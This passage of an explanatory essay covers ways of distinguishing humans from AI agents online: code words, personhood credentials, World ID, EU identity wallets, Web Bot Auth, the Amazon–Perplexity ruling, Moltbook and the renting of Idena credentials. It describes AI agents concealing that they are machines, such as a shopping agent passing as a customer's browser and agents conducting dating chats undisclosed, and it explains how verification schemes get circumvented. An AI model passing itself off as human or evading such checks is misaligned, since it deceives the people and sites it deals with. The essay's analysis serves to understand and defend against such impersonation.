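Diane Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues described this password in 2012. To find out whether chicks inherit the call or learn it, they swapped eggs between nests. The chicks begged with their foster mother's call, not their biological mother's. The experiment was small, covering 22 nests according to Smithsonian magazine or 22 eggs according to SciTechDaily.

The host mother starts singing about ten days after laying, according to SciTechDaily, so her own embryos have about five days to learn the call and a cuckoo embryo has only about two. *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk*, a later paper by the same team, explains that parents use the call to decide whether to feed a brood or abandon it.

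The password often fails, since Langmore's fairy-wrens abandoned only 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick. These chicks try out different calls. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that newly hatched ones sound much like fairy-wren chicks, and that those moved to the nests of another species, the buff-rumped thornbill, gradually changed their calls to match. This casts some doubt on how much the password achieves, although sounding like fairy-wrens in general is different from knowing one mother's call. Cuckoos were also rare where Colombelli-Négrel worked, according to National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks*, so that study provides little evidence of how often the password exposes a cuckoo.

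Any password can be guessed. If there are n equally likely calls and a chick can try g of them before its foster parents give up, its chance of success is g/n.

### Code words for families

A family can use a code word to guard against voice cloning. A fraudster can copy a grandson's voice from a video the grandson posted, but not a word that he and his grandmother chose in person. She should ask the caller for the word and never say it first. Unlike a cuckoo chick, the caller gets only one or two guesses before she hangs up.

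Suppose a real grandson remembers the family's code word 90% of the time and a fraudster guesses it once in 1,000 calls. These invented rates give a d' of about 4.4, compared with about 1.5 for people who listened to recordings of AI voices. Even if relatives sometimes forget the code word, a family could therefore do much better by asking for it than by listening for an artificial voice.

A fraudster can still steal the secret word, for example by first calling the grandson in his grandmother's cloned voice and asking for it. Changing the word after each use limits the damage. Calling back on a known number avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a secret.

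A code word works only between people who have already agreed on it. Two strangers on a dating site share no secret, so they need someone they both trust to vouch that each of them is human.

### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way to do this without revealing who anyone is. The system relies on two things that they argue AI cannot do: pass as a person in the physical world and break modern cryptography. It works like this:

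1. Someone applies to an issuer, such as a government. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person and has not already received a credential from it. The evidence has to involve a physical step at some point, such as the appointment at which the applicant once got a passport.
2. The issuer gives the person one credential, which they can keep on their phone, and stores as little information about them as possible.
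3. When a website asks for proof, the phone answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows that the holder has a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The website also receives a pseudonym that is unique to that person on that website. If the same person tries to open a second account, the website can see that the credential has already been used there.
5. The credential expires, or the holder has to confirm from time to time that they still control it. This makes a stolen or sold credential less useful.

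The pseudonyms differ between websites, so a dating site and a political forum can't use the credential to discover that they share a member, even if they and the issuer pool their records. But each site can ban a member who breaks its rules, and that person can't return with a new account under the same credential.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers to coexist, each giving a person at most one credential. A person could then hold a few credentials but not thousands.

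### World ID and government wallets

The largest private system is World ID, from World (formerly Worldcoin). Its users look into a device called an Orb, which scans their irises to check that they have not enrolled before. Adler and colleagues reported 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By late 2026, World counted about 18 million verified people, according to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026). That is about 0.2% of the world's population, so a website that required World ID would turn away nearly everyone.

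World is trying to become more useful. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the money is meant to expand World ID on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. In October, World added tools for banks, including a way to verify AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). Its app is now available in more than 150 countries, but proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*).

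Regulators in several countries have objected to how World collects data. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop scanning people after complaints that it had scanned minors, given people too little information and made it impossible to withdraw consent. That December, Bavaria's authority ordered it to give users a proper way to erase their iris data. In January 2025, Brazil's authority barred it from paying people for scans, because payment could undermine free consent. World's designers reply that the system keeps a numerical code instead of the image of the eye. Adler and colleagues note that some governments have lifted their restrictions.

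Governments already know who their residents are, so they could issue credentials without scanning anyone's eyes. The EU requires every member state to offer residents at least one free digital identity wallet by December 2026. Each wallet holds a set of identity data that the state issues once per person. The deadline is this month, so it is too early to know how many people will use them.

As they stand, the wallets are not personhood credentials. Porcelli explains that websites could recognise the same person by comparing the data they receive, and that every website requesting the data would have to register with the authorities. He proposes placing a single registered issuer between the wallet and the websites. The issuer checks the wallet once per period and signs a fixed number of digital tokens, k, without seeing them, much as someone might sign a document through a sealed envelope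 lined with carbon paper. The browser then uses one token to start a session on a website. The token shows that a trusted issuer has vouched for the visitor, but neither the website nor the issuer can link it to a name.

If a website accepts several issuers, the number of visitors that one person can appear to be in one period is at most

N = k₁ + k₂ + … 

where each k is one issuer's limit. But this limit does not hold yet. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and today's wallets let users delete a pseudonym and create another. A person could repeat this to get another k tokens each time. The EU's technical plans include a pseudonym that would close this gap, but no wallet supports it.

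### Agents that identify themselves

Honest agents can also carry credentials. Well-behaved bots have traditionally identified themselves by putting their name in each request to a website, but any other bot can copy the name. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe Web Bot Auth, a protocol that replaces the name with a signature. The agent's operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs its requests with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

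Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. Their protocol was still a draft in September 2026, but companies had already begun to use it. *web-bot-auth*, a blog post, reports that OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent, Google is experimenting with signatures, and Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and Vercel check them. These examples don't show what share of agents sign their requests, which matters more to a website deciding how to treat unsigned visitors.

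A signature shows who runs an agent but not whether its visit is welcome, as Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) points out. A missing signature doesn't expose an agent either, because most human visitors don't sign. Adler and colleagues suggest that voluntary identification could still help, because if agents with trustworthy owners prove that they have them, people will start to distrust agents that don't. This works only if websites give better treatment to agents that identify themselves than to agents that hide. But in *FP-Agent*'s test, Cloudflare's free protection stopped only one agent, which had probably identified itself.

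The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an agent that can shop on Amazon for its users. The agent did not identify itself, and Amazon complained that it passed for an ordinary customer's browser. A court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win under computer hacking laws. They reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

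The ruling concerned a temporary ban and a claim about hacking, and it doesn't stop a retailer from blocking agents by technical means, so Rijo goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. But the ruling does make American hacking law less useful against agents that shop for willing customers. The EU's duty to disclose AI probably doesn't help websites either, since it covers conversations with people. Websites that want agents to identify themselves may therefore have to offer them something in return, such as faster access.

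### People who posed as agents

On Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, humans imitated agents. Posts in which agents seemed to found a religion or declare humanity obsolete soon spread around the world, and much of their appeal depended on readers believing that a machine had come up with them.

People could easily fake such posts. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found that he could pose as any agent on Moltbook, and told Fortune (2026) that no one could verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Wiz also found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have (Roytburg, 2026).

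In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much people influenced the agents. Most agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals of four hours or more, so irregular posting suggested that a person had stepped in. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15% as autonomous, 55% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. Four of the six viral themes Li traced came from accounts with signs of human involvement, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent.

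A security breach made it possible to check this method, because Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and owners then had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts were 88% of those that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, compared with 37% overall, as we would expect if people were actively running them. However, promotional language and similar clues in the posts did not match the timing. Li's "human-influenced" group also includes agents that wrote their own posts after a person prompted them, so we don't know how many people wrote posts themselves.

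Signatures alone would not have kept people out, because a person with an agent's private key can sign a post they typed by hand. Credentials for humans have the same weakness, since a person can let an agent use theirs.

### When an agent uses a person's credential

A personhood credential shows that an account belongs to a person, but not that the person is writing the messages. Someone can prove they are human, open a dating profile and let an agent conduct every conversation. In Porcelli's design, a website can't tell whether a person or their program opened a page, and he counts this as a feature because people may want an assistant to act for them. For the other person in the conversation, an undisclosed agent is still a mimic.

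A dating site could forbid members from handing their accounts to agents, but it would need a way to catch those who did. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for behaviour such as activity at all hours, but the site would then be relying on the kind of clue that credentials were supposed to replace.

People can also rent out their credentials, as they did on Idena, a cryptocurrency network that gave each verified human one account. Every one to three weeks, all participants had the same two minutes to solve six picture puzzles, so that hardly anyone could keep up several accounts. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, found that bots failed to create fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022.

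But verified people earned between $2 and $14 for about half an hour of work per round, and "puppeteers" began paying them to pass the test and hand over their secret keys. By May 2022, 23 people or groups controlled at least 40% of accounts. Idena had tried to deter account sales by locking up a fifth of each person's earnings. Withdrawing that money destroyed the account, and a seller could still do so after the sale, so buying an account was risky. Puppeteers got around this by continuing to pay the original owners.

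Two of the three authors held Idena's currency and one of them had founded the network, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure. The problem may still be smaller in other systems, because Idena paid people to prove they were human. A credential that only opens accounts gives its holder no income to share with a puppeteer, but an operator can still offer to pay to use it.

### What one credential per person does to costs

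A credential that people can rent out can still protect humans by making impersonation more expensive. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging such services by how much an attacker has to pay for each additional identity. By 2010, according to Porcelli, people would solve CAPTCHAs for as little as $1 per thousand. By contrast, a thousand people would have earned at least $2,000 per round at Idena's rewards.

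We can add this to the earlier calculation, in which operators run more agents until the share that receivers accept falls to the cost ratio, k/b. Suppose renting a credential costs R and the operator can make m attempts with it before having to rent another. Each attempt then costs

k + R/m

In the online surveys, an attempt costs an operator about $0.05 and a success pays $1.50. The table assumes that renting a credential costs $10, which is within the range of Idena's rewards, and that receivers' discriminability (d') stays at 1.

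| Surveys allowed per rented credential | Cost per attempt | Cost ratio | Humans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | about $0.05 | 0.03 | 20% |
| 100 | $0.15 | 0.10 | 39% |
| 20 | $0.55 | 0.37 | 75% |
| 6 | $1.72 | above 1 | Agents lose money even if they always pass |

In this example, the credential helps because it lets the survey company limit how many surveys each person takes, not because it makes agents easier to recognise. Without a limit, it does nothing for humans. Adler and colleagues likewise expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to AI, if a website lets each credential open any number of accounts. But a limit of six surveys would also stop a human who takes surveys for a living.

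Higher costs are least effective against operators who need only a few identities. Adding 52 false respondents could have changed the leader in any of the polls Westwood examined. At $10 each, their credentials would cost $520, which a political campaign could easily afford. A fraudster who can take thousands of dollars from one victim can also afford to rent a new credential after every ban. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have an agent commit fraud through their only verified dating profile, but argue that one such profile does less harm than hundreds running at once.

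A dishonest issuer would be more dangerous than people who rent out their credentials. It could sign tokens for machines, and every website that accepts its tokens would admit those machines until the website's operators noticed and stopped trusting the issuer.

### Exclusion, surveillance and power

If websites start to require a credential, people who can't get one will lose access. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document, and they expect refugees in particular to have difficulty. They recommend using credentials for optional features instead of basic access, and keeping another route to essential services. They also point out that going without credentials may exclude people, because if nobody can tell humans from agents, websites and their users may distrust all strangers, which would harm some groups more than others.

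Another way to reduce exclusion is to do without identity documents. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that systems based on identity leave people vulnerable to exclusion, theft and coercion. It examines alternatives such as the "pseudonym party", where everyone present receives one anonymous token. Holding all the parties at the same time limits each person to one token, because nobody can attend two at once. But this would exclude people who can't travel, and attendees can sell their tokens as easily as any other credential.

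The designers address fears of surveillance mainly with unlinkable pseudonyms. These prevent websites from tracking someone through the credential, but websites can still track the person by browser fingerprint or network address. In Porcelli's design, a government that ran the issuer would not see which websites people visited, though it would know who had obtained tokens and how often. It could also cancel someone's identity data, and that person would be unable to get more tokens once their current ones expired. A hostile government could use this to silence critics.

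A credential system that protects anonymity perfectly could still make people less willing to speak if they don't trust it. Few people can check the cryptography themselves, and dissidents have the most to lose if the designers are wrong. Readers may also start to dismiss anything posted without a credential, including posts by people who avoided one out of fear.

Adler and colleagues reply that without anonymous credentials, websites under pressure from AI agents may demand full identification. Age checks in the United States support this concern. Porcelli cites research showing that one company serves more than 60% of the websites that verify age in states that require it, and that it often asks visitors for a face photo, a government document and the name of the website. An anonymous credential would reveal much less, but companies that profit from personal data may have little interest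 in offering one.

*Personhood credentials* has several authors who worked at OpenAI or Microsoft, which sell AI agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company that led the early development of World ID. The paper discloses this connection and doesn't endorse World ID or any other system, but readers can reasonably ask whether AI companies with these interests should help decide how people prove they are human.

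Having several issuers would prevent any one of them from deciding who counts as a person online. It would also give each person more credentials to rent out. If a website accepts ten issuers, an operator can get up to ten identities from each person it pays. Accepting only two issuers would reduce that maximum to two, but it would lock out anyone both refused.
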